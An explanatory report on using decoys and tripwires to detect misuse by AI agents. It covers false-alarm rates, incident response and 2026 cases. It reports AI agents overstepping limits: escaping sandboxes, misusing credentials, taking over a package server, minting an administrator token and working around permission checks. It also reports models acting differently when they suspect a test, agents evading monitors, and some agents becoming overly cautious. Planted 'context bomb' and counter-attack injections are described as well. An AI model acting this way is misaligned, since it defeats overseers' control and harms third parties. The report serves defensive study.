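A company can't calculate its detection rate from its alerts, because they don't include the misuse its tripwires missed. It has to stage misuse and count how many cases raise an alarm. If 8 of 20 staged cases of different kinds do, the measured rate is 40%, and the true rate for cases like those is probably between 22% and 61%. The 12 misses are more useful than the rate because they show what to fix. If the intruder never came near a decoy, the company needs one on that route. If the intruder saw the decoy and ignored it, the decoy needs to look more useful or more real. If the intruder touched the decoy and no alarm went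 off, someone has to repair the alert.

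## False alarms and what a trip proves

Staging misuse shows a company what its tripwires miss, but not how often harmless work sets them off. Advice on decoys often assumes that harmless work never triggers one. Ghifiardi gives the usual reasoning that legitimate users never touch a fake asset, so any touch is a high-confidence signal. FDD took the same view of decoy accounts, and Valenzuela of planted tokens.

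The premise is reasonable for people because they know their own jobs. A nurse knows which patients are on the ward and has no reason to open a record for John F. Kennedy. An AI agent often starts a run knowing little about the systems around it. It learns by listing folders, reading configuration files and trying what it finds, so behaviour that would look like snooping in a person can be ordinary work. If it finds two keys, it may have to judge from the surrounding text alone which one to use.

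### A legitimate agent takes the bait

On 14 November 2026, Ghifiardi tested the premise by putting one legitimate agent among a group of attacking agents. The attackers targeted the gateway from his earlier studies, whose diagnostic page returned a fake key. They had roles such as scouting and collecting credentials. Every agent had its own signed identity, so the gateway could cut off one without affecting the others. He ran four engagements, each only once.

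| Engagement | What controlled the agents | Attackers cut off | Legitimate agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A fixed script, no model | 4 | Exported the records before and after the cut-offs |
| B | A model with 4 billion parameters | 4 of 5 | Used the fake key and lost its access |
| C | A model with 9.7 billion parameters | 0 of 5 | Ran out of time |
| D | The same model as in C, with different limits | 3 of 5 | Saw the fake key but didn't use it; never exported |

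In engagement B, the legitimate agent had the correct key in its prompt. It opened the diagnostic page anyway, found the fake key, used that instead of its own, and lost its access. No one had attacked it or given it hidden instructions. The decoy caused this failure. If the diagnostic page had returned "not found", as in Ghifiardi's version with hardening alone, the agent would not have had a second key to choose.

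The cut-offs in engagement D worked as intended. The three attackers lost access as soon as they used the fake key, 39 to 59 seconds after the gateway served it. The gateway then refused 58 further requests from them, including attempts to use the same fake key minutes later, while the other agents kept their access. The attackers exported nothing, but the decoy was not the only reason, because all 90 export requests in that engagement went to an address that didn't exist.

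Engagement A can't test the premise, because a script touches only what its author tells it to. Engagement C provides little evidence, because six agents shared one machine and completed only about five turns each before time ran out. That leaves two legitimate, model-controlled agents that had a real chance to use the fake key, and one of them used it. Two agents are too few to estimate a false alarm rate, and both models were tiny, so a stronger model might have kept to its own key. But one case is enough to disprove the premise that legitimate agents never use the bait. Ghifiardi concludes that use of the bait is a strong but not conclusive signal, and he favours responses that a defender can reverse.

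### Siren: reaching outside and misusing what is there

Siren, an evaluation of sandbox escapes that O’Rahilly and Kaviani published on 24 November 2026, provides evidence on much stronger models. It gives Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and places something useful outside. It has more than 1,700 scenarios based on 26 sandboxes, which range from light separation to full virtual machines, according to Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026). Each sandbox has a configuration error or a publicly known flaw that is easy to find, so the test measures whether a model uses the weakness to escape more than whether it can find one.

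The area outside contains a file, a credential or an imitation of an internet service that would help with the task. Some tasks are impossible to finish without leaving. The instructions also add temptation, for instance by asking for a thorough search or stressing urgency, but they never permit leaving. AI judges rejected texts that gave permission or seemed unrealistic.

Siren records whether the model looked at or tried to access anything outside, whether it used the decoy, and whether it used the decoy in a way that no reasonable reading of the scenario allows. Anthropic calls this last outcome misaligned use. Recent models looked or reached outside 21% to 32% of the time, according to Anthropic's announcement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026). Misaligned use was rarer, at 0.6% to 1.6% for the four recent models, according to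 Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*. The rate was higher for two older models, at 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5.

If a tripwire had gone off whenever a recent model reached or looked outside, only about 2% to 8% of those trips would have involved misaligned use, going by the ends of the two ranges. The two measures are easy to confuse. ETV Bharat reports the range for misaligned use, 0.6% to 1.6%, as the share of cases in which the models fell for the trap, and the Russian site iXBT, in *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026), reports it as the share in which they tried to escape. A security team that treats every trip as misuse also confuses the two measures, and so overcounts misuse.

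### Diligence and confusion

Many of the other trips may have come from diligence. An agent told to search everywhere may look beyond what it was given if it can't finish the task otherwise. The researchers also ran the scenarios with parts of the tempting text removed. Phrases about searching widely or about permissions may have prompted some of the trips, according to Head Topics' Japanese summary, *Anthropicが「わざとセキュリティの甘いサンドボックスにAIを配置して行動を観察する」というセキュリティ評価手法「Siren」について解説*. Anthropic has also described cases outside this evaluation in which Claude models "helpfully" escaped a sandbox.

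A confused agent can set off the same alert as one with a harmful aim. Clubic describes a typical case of misaligned use in which the agent reads a credential outside the sandbox and runs a command with it, convinced that its task allows this. The researchers take this as a sign that the model puts the task ahead of security. So even a confirmed case of misuse may involve no aim beyond finishing the work. Anthropic expects less capable models to misread situations more often, and more capable ones to find ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. As models improve, they may therefore set off fewer tripwires by mistake and more by working around restrictions.

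Whether these trips are false alarms depends on what the company wants the alarm to detect. If the rule is that nothing may leave the sandbox, every crossing is a real violation, and the company should repair the hole whatever the agent intended. If the alarm is meant to detect an agent that abuses what it finds, more than nine in ten of the trips in Siren would be false alarms. The company should decide which it wants before installing the tripwire, because the same alert could justify repairing the sandbox under the first purpose and withdrawing the agent under the second.

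Written rules remove much of the ambiguity. Anthropic added a description of the sandbox and six rules to the models' instructions. According to Infobae, the rules forbid reading the host machine's files, using credentials unrelated to the task and sending data to unapproved destinations, and they require the agent to stop and report if it lacks something it needs. The rate of reaching outside the sandbox fell by 68% to 96%, to about 2% or less for the recent models. If an agent trips a monitor despite such a rule, its action is harder to explain as diligence, although the agent may still have misunderstood.

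The rules worked less well on Mythos 5, which still reached outside in almost a quarter of scenarios, according to Clubic. The rules cut every model's rate by at least 68%, so without them Mythos 5 must have reached outside in roughly three quarters of scenarios or more. At most about a third of its trips would then have been misaligned use, compared with 2% to 8% for the recent models. The share of a tripwire's trips that are misaligned use can therefore differ considerably between two versions of a model.

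### Models that suspect a test

Anthropic warns that the Siren rates are not estimates of how often agents leave their sandboxes in real use. The scenarios are unusually tempting, and the models ran without the commercial products' safeguards. The models also often suspected they were being tested. According to Clubic, Sonnet 5.5 raised the possibility in its written reasoning in 67% of scenarios. The four recent models did so in 43% to 67% of scenarios, and the two older models in 29% and 36%.

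The models that behaved better also suspected a test more often. If suspicion made them careful, they would misuse identities and permissions more in real work than in Siren. But training could have produced both the caution and the suspicion, and the researchers can't separate the two explanations. They attribute part of the improvement to training that discourages crossing boundaries, but say this doesn't fully explain the result for Mythos 5.2.

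A worst-case calculation puts some limit on the effect. If Sonnet 5.5's overall rate of misaligned use was 1.6%, the top of the range, and all of it happened in the 33% of scenarios where the model didn't mention a test, its rate in those scenarios would be about 5%. That is still far below the 25.8% for Mythos 5. The calculation assumes that a model writes down its suspicions, which it may not always do.

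The effect could also go the other way. *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* reports that O'Rahilly told reporters Claude sometimes kept to its limits better in other Anthropic experiments when it believed the situation was real. A model that believes it is in a hacking exercise might reasonably assume it is supposed to find the hole. In that case Siren would overstate how often agents reach outside during ordinary work, and a company would see fewer harmless trips than it would expect from the 21% to 32%.

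A good result before release can also be misleading. In its assessment of incidents during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment as severe as these incidents showed. It has since added evaluations of the behaviours involved, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted scope.

### Ten real cases in 10,000 runs

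Even a very low false alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms if misuse is rare. In Ghifiardi's engagement B, four of the five cut-offs hit attackers, a precision of 80%, but five of the six agents were attackers. Precision could be much lower in a company, where almost every run is harmless.

Precision depends on three numbers:

precision = *b* × *D* / (*b* × *D* + (1 − *b*) × *F*)

where *b* is the share of runs that involve misuse, *D* is the detection rate and *F* is the false alarm rate. Suppose a company has 10,000 agent runs a day and 10 of them involve misuse. Its tripwire catches 26.6% of misuse, as in the earlier example of the fake key, which gives 2.66 real alarms a day on average. The other 9,990 runs produce the false ones.

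| False alarm rate | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.9 | 2.66 | 3% |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 2.66 | 21% |
| 0.01% | 1.0 | 2.66 | 73% |
| 0.003% | 0.3 | 2.66 | 90% |

At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, one harmless run in 1,000 sets off the tripwire, and only about one in five alarms is real. At 0.01%, nearly three in four are real. Improving detection helps less. If the company kept the 0.1% rate but raised detection from 26.6% to 95.9%, the rate Tracebit reports for takeovers, only 49% of alarms would be real.

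The 10 misuse cases are an assumption, but they can be compared with one figure. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found the model working around permission checks, or starting other agents with the checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single replies from the model). If a run had ten completions, that would mean fewer than 10 such runs in 10,000. The figure covers only overstepping by one company's model that the monitoring caught, so it leaves out stolen identities and is weak evidence about hijacking elsewhere.

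When misuse is rarer, precision falls even if the tripwire works just as well. With one misuse case a day instead of 10, a false alarm rate of 0.01% gives a precision of 21%, the same as a rate of 0.1% gave with 10 cases. A company that makes its agents safer can therefore expect a larger share of its alarms to be false.

A trip is still strong evidence. At a detection rate of 26.6% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it multiplies the odds of misuse by 266. The odds that a given run involved misuse rise from about 1 to 1,000 before the alarm to about 1 to 4 after it. That easily justifies looking at the run, but it is not enough to conclude that someone has attacked the company.

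Extra tripwires add false alarms as well as detections. Three independent tripwires with these rates catch 60.5% of misuse but produce about 30 false alarms a day, so precision drops from 21% to 17%. If the company acted only on runs that touched at least two of the three, and the touches were independent, it would catch 17% of misuse with about one false alarm a month, for a precision of 98%. In practice the touches wouldn't be independent, because a program that reads every file on a server touches every file decoy on it.

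### Harmless causes and how to reduce them

Many false alarms come from programs that routinely touch everything, such as search indexers and build systems. Security scanners look for exposed keys, and some try each key to see whether it still works, as a thief would with a honeytoken.

These causes recur, so a single change can prevent many false alarms. If nine of the ten daily false alarms in the example come from one indexer, excluding it raises precision from 21% to 73%, although each exclusion also has a drawback.

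| Harmless cause | What it sets off | Change that reduces it | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search indexers and backup programs | Decoy documents | Exclude their accounts | An intruder using one of those accounts raises no alarm |
| Build systems and link previews | Decoy web addresses | Raise the alarm on a submitted form or a reused value, not on a visit | Misses an intruder who only looks |
| Security scanners | Fake keys, decoy servers | Exclude the scanner's identity, or have it skip the decoys | The scanner's settings may reveal the decoys |
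| Developers on shared machines | Fake keys | Put the decoys where only agents work | Leaves the developers' machines uncovered |
| Honest agents short of access | Fake keys and secrets, fake hostnames | State the boundary and give the agent a way to report problems | The agent may finish fewer tasks |
| Agents cleaning up old credentials | Fake keys and secrets | Exempt the decoys from that task | The exemption may reveal the decoys |
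| Emergency drills and decoy checks | Emergency roles, any decoy | Announce the test and its time window | A real touch in that window may pass as a test |

An exclusion should depend on an account the program must authenticate to, not on a network address or a reported software name. It should also cover only the expected action. Indexing involves opening a decoy document but not logging in with a password from it, so the login should still raise an alarm.

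The simplest way to reduce false alarms from honest agents is to give them a working credential and tell them plainly not to use any other. General rules like Siren's don't name the decoys, so an intruder who reads them learns little about where the tripwires are. The legitimate agent in engagement B shows that supplying the right key isn't always enough. Whoever writes the task can also help by leaving out phrases such as "search everywhere" or stating where the search should end.

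An agent that finds an exposed key also needs a harmless way to respond, such as reporting it. When Anthropic gave its models a tool for reporting flaws in the sandbox, the rate at which they reached outside it fell by 7 to 33 percentage points, according to Clubic. With another tool that showed whether a different model had already reported the flaw, the recent models reached outside in 1.1% to 10% of scenarios. In a company, the security team would know from a report of a planted key that the agent had seen the decoy without using it.

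A company could also have a second model compare each command with the user's request before it runs, as Claude Code's auto mode does. When researchers replayed Siren's episodes of misaligned use, this check blocked the first command towards the decoy in 96% to 100% of cases. They had tuned the check on those same episodes, so the result is probably too favourable, and they tested only shell commands. The result also doesn't show how many legitimate commands the check would block, so a company can't use it to estimate the false alarm rate.

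Together, the rules, the reporting tools and the command check reduced misaligned use to 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5. But two models' completion rates fell by about nine percentage points on tasks they could have done without leaving. Some agents evidently became too cautious, and a company would have to weigh that lost work against the time its staff spend on false alarms.

Before connecting a tripwire to an automatic cut-off, a company can let it record trips for a while without acting on them. If 3,000 harmless runs produce no trip, the false alarm rate is probably below 0.1%. Showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 harmless runs without a trip, which is three days of runs for the company in the example and most of a year for one with 100 runs a day. The result applies only to the agents and tasks tested, so the company should repeat the test whenever it changes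 the model.

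## What to do when the alarm sounds

Testing can make false alarms rare, but whoever answers an alarm still has to act before knowing whether it is false. Suppose someone reads `prod-payments-key`, a fake entry the company put in its secrets store to watch its coding agent. The log shows that the request used the agent's cloud role and came from its container's address. An attacker may have hijacked the agent, or the agent may have read every secret in the store while looking for a database password. The company has to limit the damage from a possible attack without doing much harm if there was none.

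### One alarm, in order

The company first checks that the alarm really came from the secrets store's log, because an attacker who can fake alarms can use them to shut down honest agents.

The company then identifies the agent and the person or task behind it. The name of the cloud role isn't enough if several copies of the agent share it, so the company needs a record that links each login to one run, and each run to the user who started it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. Many workloads in OpenAI's research environment had been sharing one credential for an internal package server, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, so the credential alone couldn't show which agent had used it.

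The next step is to limit access. This has to cover the cloud role, any tokens the agent holds for the code-hosting site and the issue tracker, and any other agents it has started. If the response is urgent, the company can suspend the identity shown in the alarm immediately and trace the person behind it afterwards.

Then the company preserves the record. Each of its containers exists for one task, so the ordinary clean-up would delete the evidence. The company should freeze the container instead, and copy the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls to storage that no agent can write to. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for customers who build agents on its models, advises them to keep their own records of requests and tool calls, because OpenAI's alerts may not include a reason and don't include a complete history. Preserved files also helped OpenAI recognise what its own agents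 had done. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after its break-in.

The company also has to replace any real credentials the agent may have seen. The secrets store's log lists the other entries the agent read. The company should replace these credentials after the suspension, because an agent that still has access can read the new ones. It should start with keys that can create other keys, because an agent holding one can make new credentials when the company revokes the old ones. On 19 July, agents in another OpenAI evaluation found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in a readable cache, and used it to make themselves a new administrator token.

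Investigators compare what the agent did with what the user asked for. They also look for changes the agent has already made, because stopping it doesn't undo a deleted table or a sent email.

Finally, the company restores the agent or removes it. Restoring it too early can undo the earlier work. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken over the package server. The responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the server, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents were reaching the internet through a different flaw in the same software. The rebuild happened to erase a message board that the agents used to coordinate, according to OpenAI's public account. But the response's leaders didn't know how significant the board was, and the agents soon made another.

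### Forged and replayed alarms

If suspension is automatic, an attacker could cut off an honest agent by sending a fake alarm about it. Ghifiardi's gateway, which refused an attacker's request within 303 milliseconds, has several safeguards against this, including accepting alarms only from a program that shares a secret with it. For each alarm, the program calculates a short code, called an HMAC, from the message and the secret. If someone changes the client's name in the message, the code no longer matches, and they can't calculate a new one without the secret.

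The other two checks prevent replay, in which an attacker records a genuine alarm and sends it again after the defender has cleared the client. The gateway rejects alarms more than 30 seconds old, so it needs to store only the last 30 seconds of event numbers. Ghifiardi's version keeps these numbers in memory, along with its record of revoked clients. A restart would presumably erase both, so the gateway could accept a recent alarm twice and a revoked client could regain access. A production system should save both to disk.

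OpenAI instead sends the customer a signed message containing only the alert's identifier, and the customer's program uses its own key to fetch the details from OpenAI. An attacker who invents an identifier gains little, because the request for details fails. The same alert can arrive more than once, so the program also has to recognise duplicates.

None of these measures helps when an attacker provokes a genuine alarm. Someone could put a stolen honeytoken in a bug report and trick an honest agent into using it. The alarm would be new and validly signed, but the attacker would have chosen which agent the company suspends. The company can limit what the attacker gains by keeping the suspension short.

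### Six responses compared

| Response | Speed | Harm if the alarm is false | Evidence kept | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | Immediate, but stops nothing | None | Everything the agent goes on to do | Nothing |
| Warn the agent | By its next turn | Small; it may give up honest work | Most, though its behaviour may change | That someone is watching |
| Block the action | Before the action runs, if the check comes first | One failed step | The attempt and whatever it tries next | Which action failed, and perhaps why |
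| Suspend the identity | Under a second in a laboratory; longer if old tokens still work | The task stalls | The refused requests, and the container if the company keeps it | That its access has gone |
| End the run | Seconds, though scripts may continue | Unfinished work, possibly in a bad state | Only what the company saved first | Nothing more, but an outside operator will notice |
| Stop all related agents | Minutes to days | Every honest task in the group stops | A wide record, if the company freezes the agents before deleting anything | The same as ending one run |

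Logging alone suits a new tripwire whose false alarm rate nobody knows yet. It also lets investigators see what an intruder wants, but it doesn't stop the intruder.

A blocked agent can still try another route, and the block message can help it find one. Speakeasy's *Blocked tool calls get their own page the agent can reason about* describes a product that gives the agent the reason for each block, so that it doesn't invent one. An honest agent can then report the problem, but a hijacked agent could use the same message to work out which object to avoid. In the test by the security lab Irregular, agents that got feedback from a tripwire usually found a way past it. A sensible compromise is to tell the agent that it lacks access and whom to ask, without revealing that the object was a decoy.

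The problem is worse during training, because a model that loses reward whenever a monitor fires may learn to evade the monitor. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier for evaluations that blocks an attempted escape before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic built a modified version for training environments that is intended not to reward evasion, but the post doesn't describe the changes.

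Ending the task does little harm in an evaluation, since the developer can run it again. It could do serious harm when an agent is halfway through moving a database. In that case the company may prefer to block the suspicious action and let a person decide about the rest of the task.

Stopping all related agents takes the longest because someone has to find them. OpenAI stopped the evaluation involved on 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all workloads using that family of research models. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version. It is now building tools to halt evaluations by workload, agent or task.

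### Why a short suspension suits an uncertain alarm

Suspending an identity is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

where *p* is the chance that the alarm is real, *H* is the harm that suspension would prevent if it is, and *C* is the cost if it isn't. At a precision of 21%, *H* has to be more than about 3.8 times *C*. A defender usually can't do much about *H* after the alarm, but can make *C* small by choosing a response that is brief, narrow and easy to reverse.

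Ghifiardi's gateway revokes one client for 15 minutes. A company with ten false alarms a day would lose two and a half hours of agent time if it did the same, but about 240 hours if it withdrew each identity until an administrator issued a new one the next day. Ghifiardi, who has seen his gateway cut off a legitimate agent, recommends brief, narrow responses for this reason. A response stays narrow only if each agent has its own identity. Blocking a network address can also cut off everyone else who shares it.

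The suspension ends after 15 minutes, so a real intruder regains access if nobody has looked at the alarm by then. A later version of Ghifiardi's gateway renews the suspension when a new alert arrives, but an intruder who waits won't trigger one. The suspension should therefore last somewhat longer than a person normally takes to review the alarm, and should continue if the review hasn't happened. This makes false alarms more disruptive at night unless someone is on call.

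### Who decides, and how quickly

A program can safely check the signature, find the run, suspend the identity, freeze the container and page someone, because these steps do little harm if the alarm is false. A person has to judge whether the agent misused its access and whether to restore it. A person should also decide when to replace a credential that other systems depend on, stop a whole group of agents, or tell another organisation that its data may be at risk.

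OpenAI's technical report sets out escalation rules for a system that monitors the written reasoning and actions of the company's agents. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page quickly.

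Even if everyone meets both targets, up to an hour could pass before the pause. That is far too slow for an attack like the one in which an agent reached a company's key vault in five minutes, so these rules can't replace automatic suspension. They help when staff are unsure, because doubt now leads to a pause.

In an earlier case, on 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged a scan of OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scan to an evaluation whose agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop, and the activity continued until the server failed on 4 July. The staff had found the cause of the alarm but had not shown that it was false. Another team had seen some of the same behaviour in late May. OpenAI has since conceded that some early signals could have led to an earlier response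 (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

Anthropic found that its human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags from automated monitors as false positives, so faulty training environments stayed in use longer than they should have. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. A company could do the same for tripwires by requiring reviewers who dismiss an alarm to record the harmless activity that set it off.

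These rules require considerable staffing. In the earlier example with 10,000 runs a day and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the company gets about 12.7 alarms a day, real and false. If each takes 30 minutes, that is more than six hours of work a day. Having someone awake at all times takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, before holidays and illness. Larger developers have a harder problem. According to AiNews, OpenAI's earlier monitor reviewed tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents. Even a false alarm rate of 0.01% would produce 1,000 false alarms for every 10 million runs.

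Official guidance is more general. On 1 May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), according to CISA (2026). The guide treats excessive privileges and unclear accountability as separate risks. The security association ASIS International reports that the guide recommends handling AI agents within established security frameworks, including those for incident response, and warns that agents can obscure what caused an action. TinyFish quotes a passage telling organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. This supports a reversible suspension over a permanent removal, but it doesn't specify how long a company should wait.

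### Context bombs

A decoy can also trigger an automatic response that needs no one on call. In July 2026, Tracebit published tests of what it calls a context bomb, a short text hidden in a decoy and designed to trigger an attacking model's safety guardrails. The model or its provider then stops the work. Tracebit put each text in a decoy entry in a secrets store, so reading it also sent an ordinary alert.

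References to dangerous biology worked best on the leading Western models. For Chinese models run by Chinese providers, Tracebit used Chinese-language references to politically sensitive subjects. It largely avoided texts about hacking, because an agent that has reached the decoy has already shown it is willing to hack.

A model that refuses when shown such a text alone often ignores it in the middle of an attack, after reading tens of thousands of tokens of other material. Tracebit therefore tried many candidates on agents doing routine work in a small imitation account and kept only those that still worked. It then tested these in an AWS account with about 300 resources and ten possible attack paths. The agents started with a low-privilege key and instructions to explore fully and act stealthily where possible.

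| Outcome | Clean runs | Runs with a context bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Completed at least one attack path | 91% | 15% |
| Gained full administrator access | 57% | 5% |
| Gained administrator access and a lasting foothold | 36% | 1% |
| Average attack paths completed | 1.53 | 0.16 |

The 152 runs cover five models, each tested with and without a context bomb, or about 15 runs per combination if Tracebit divided them evenly. Claude Opus 4.8 gained administrator access in 93% of clean runs and in none with a context bomb. Zero successes in 15 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%. Kimi K2.6 was the least affected, completing at least one path in 80% of clean runs and 22% of runs with a context bomb.

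The clean account in the July test contained no decoy, so the test can't separate the effect of the text from that of the decoy. In Tracebit's October follow-up, the baseline accounts contained ordinary decoys, and agents still reached an objective in 70 of 71 runs. This suggests that the text caused most of the effect in July, although the two tests used somewhat different models and measures.

Tracebit now offers context bombs as an option in its decoy product, so it has a commercial interest in these results. As of July, it had not tested models stripped of their safety training. Schneier (2026) points out in *Prompt Injections for Defense* that the method works only on agents with guardrails, and he expects more attackers to run models without them. One reader of his blog predicts that attackers will notice their agents stopping and filter out the context bombs. Tracebit has published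 its context bombs on GitHub, which helps other defenders but also makes such a filter easier to write.

A context bomb can also stop the company's own agents. Tracebit suggests using texts that affect only models the company doesn't use. That protects honest agents, but the text then won't stop a hijacked company agent, which runs on the same models as the honest ones. Placing the decoy carefully also helps, since an honest agent that fetches one named secret is unlikely to read it.

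A model's refusal doesn't contain the attacker either, because they still have the stolen key and can start again with another model. The company still has to suspend the identity and investigate, as Tracebit also advises.

The October study, Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs*, uses "context bombs" for a wider group of traps, including false documents, decoy services with endless pages, and encrypted files that an agent spends time trying to crack. These traps don't depend on a refusal, and Tracebit excluded runs where a model refused, so the study doesn't repeat the July test. The traps might work on models without safety training, but the seven models in the study all came from established developers.

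Tracebit ran 773 assessments, each limited to two hours, and tested nine techniques separately and together. With all nine in place, agents reached an objective in 13 of 70 runs. Four of the models went from 39 successes in 40 runs to none. OpenAI's Astra still succeeded in 8 of 10 runs but completed fewer objectives per run.

The delay that traps cause may matter more to a defender than the final number of runs in which agents reach an objective. After five minutes, agents had reached one in 41 of the 71 baseline runs and in none of the 70 runs with all nine traps. With encrypted files as the only trap, one model, GLM, took an average of 31 minutes to reach its first objective instead of 4, though it reached one in all ten runs. The extra 27 minutes could be enough for someone on call to respond.

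A trap can also backfire. When given a fake security report that labelled real targets as decoys, four models succeeded in only 2 of 40 runs, but Astra reached objectives sooner with the report than without it. A company would have to keep testing its traps against new models, which would be hard for a team that has trouble answering its alerts.

### Striking back

These traps all work inside the defender's own systems. A counter-attack would instead try to take control of the attacking agent or reach the machine it runs on. Mantis, a research system that Ghifiardi cites, hides instructions in decoy services to disrupt attacking agents or turn them against their operators.

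The strongest argument for counter-attack is speed. A planted instruction takes effect as soon as the attacker's agent reads it, possibly before anyone has seen the alert. Counter-attack might also reveal who is behind an attack, or stop the same attacker from moving on to other victims. And attackers can't easily protect their agents. According to Help Net Security, the UK's NCSC has warned that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, because language models have no built-in separation between data and instructions.

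The main objection to counter-attacking is that the defender may hit the wrong target. OpenAI's agents relayed some of their traffic through a container belonging to an uninvolved customer of the cloud company Modal, and they stored files in a stranger's account at another service. A counter-attack on the apparent source would have damaged those systems. Even an accurate counter-attack would have hit OpenAI, which hadn't intended the attack and stopped the evaluation once it understood what was happening.

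The instruction may also reach a legitimate agent. Ghifiardi's legitimate agent triggered a decoy with no attacker involved. If a search indexer copied a hostile instruction from a decoy, a company's own assistant could pick it up, and the company would have hijacked its own agent. Counter-attacking is also legally risky, because computer-crime laws generally make no exception for victims who break into an attacker's machine, and it may destroy evidence that investigators need.

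For an ordinary company, these objections outweigh the gain in speed, since an automatic suspension already provides most of it. Contacting the organisation at the other end can also work quickly. On the day OpenAI's responders found the Hugging Face credentials and contacted Hugging Face, the two companies compared what they had and found evidence that they were investigating the same intrusion.

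## What decoys caught and what went unnoticed in 2026

By the time OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, both companies had noticed that something was wrong. In other 2026 cases, the victim noticed nothing, or weeks passed before anyone noticed. Of the five publicised cases described here, only the first is known to have involved a decoy.

### Amazon's decoys and the stolen model keys

In the first case, attackers misused API keys for language models, using agents that ran on ARTEX, the attack framework Microsoft also described. According to Cybernews, the agents took keys from AI applications exposed to the internet, checked that they worked and added them to a shared pool. The agents then used the stolen keys, at the owners' expense, to make the model requests they needed to find more keys.

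Amazon noticed the ARTEX agents through MadPot, its worldwide network of decoy sensors. Some sensors posed as popular services for reaching language models, and the agents sent them requests that contained the agents' own operating memory, including records of their attacks. The agents probably mistook the decoys for real model services. An agent sends its instructions and notes to the model with each request, so whoever runs the decoy receives both.

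Amazon learned far more from the notes than it would have from seeing someone use a fake key. The operators had told the agents to work through a fixed sequence of countries, to put companies' production sites ahead of personal projects, and to grade each stolen credential by what it could reach. The notes listed hundreds of targets, though the attackers had not necessarily breached all of them. Amazon notified cloud customers who might be affected.

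Accounts of the delay differ. Cybernews reports that the campaign began on 3 October and that Amazon disrupted it on 5 November, which would mean the decoys took about a month to expose it. But on Amazon's security blog, CJ Moses gives those dates as the period when MadPot captured the requests. By his account, the decoys were recording the agents from 3 October, and the campaign may have started earlier. The FBI says attackers have used ARTEX since at least August, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. Amazon published its findings on 13 November, so its analysts recognised the activity at most 41 days after the first capture.

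An analyst could easily need some of that time. MadPot records about 2 billion threat interactions a day, according to Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026), or more than 60 billion over the capture period. In 2026, a new sensor typically received its first attack on AI software after 107 minutes, down from 19.5 hours in 2024. Spitzner's promise of 5 or 10 alerts a day doesn't hold for decoys on the open internet, where touches are routine. These decoys are useful for studying attackers, but a company can't page someone for every touch.

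The decoy in the attackers' path in this case belonged to Amazon, not to the organisations whose keys they stole. Those organisations may have learned of the theft only when Amazon told them. A fake model key in each application would probably have warned the application's owner sooner, because the agents tested the keys they took. This assumes that the model provider or a decoy service could recognise the key as fake.

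Other captures from 2026 suggest how quickly the warning might have come. In another MadPot case, a visitor found a tool for obtaining cloud credentials on a decoy tool server and tried the credentials within 10 seconds. It then carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes. Amazon concluded with moderate confidence that the visitor was an autonomous AI agent. The security blog ai.rud.is (2026) describes a machine that took a decoy AWS credential from a honeypot on 3 September and used it 10 seconds later in a failed call to one of Amazon's cheapest language models. The blog also reports the same interval in earlier cases, "on different days, from different continents".

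In *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries*, the decoy company Tracebit reports running the ARTEX framework 59 times in AWS. Every run touched a decoy, usually within five minutes. With 59 runs, the true hit rate for that set-up is probably at least 94%, but a victim's systems may look quite different from Tracebit's test account.

### Three weeks on a stolen key at METR

The second victim was METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do. In March 2026 someone stole one of its API keys, which gave access to publicly available models. Over three weeks the thief used about $600,000 worth of credits, according to METR (2026). The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR did not have to pay this sum.

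METR's own staff discovered the theft when they recognised that a large increase in model usage did not belong to any evaluation. METR doesn't give the date of the discovery. If the discovery ended the thief's use of the key, the delay was about three weeks.

According to METR, the theft went unnoticed for so long partly because its evaluations use huge volumes of text and its staff were used to odd error messages about usage limits, many of them spurious. The internal dashboard also didn't show all users when requests were hitting those limits. Because METR wasn't paying, no budget ran out, and at the time nobody could set a spending limit on a key of this kind.

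A monitor that looks for unusual volume works poorly when the work is this heavy and irregular, but a single use of a decoy key would have stood out. METR does not mention a decoy in its account.

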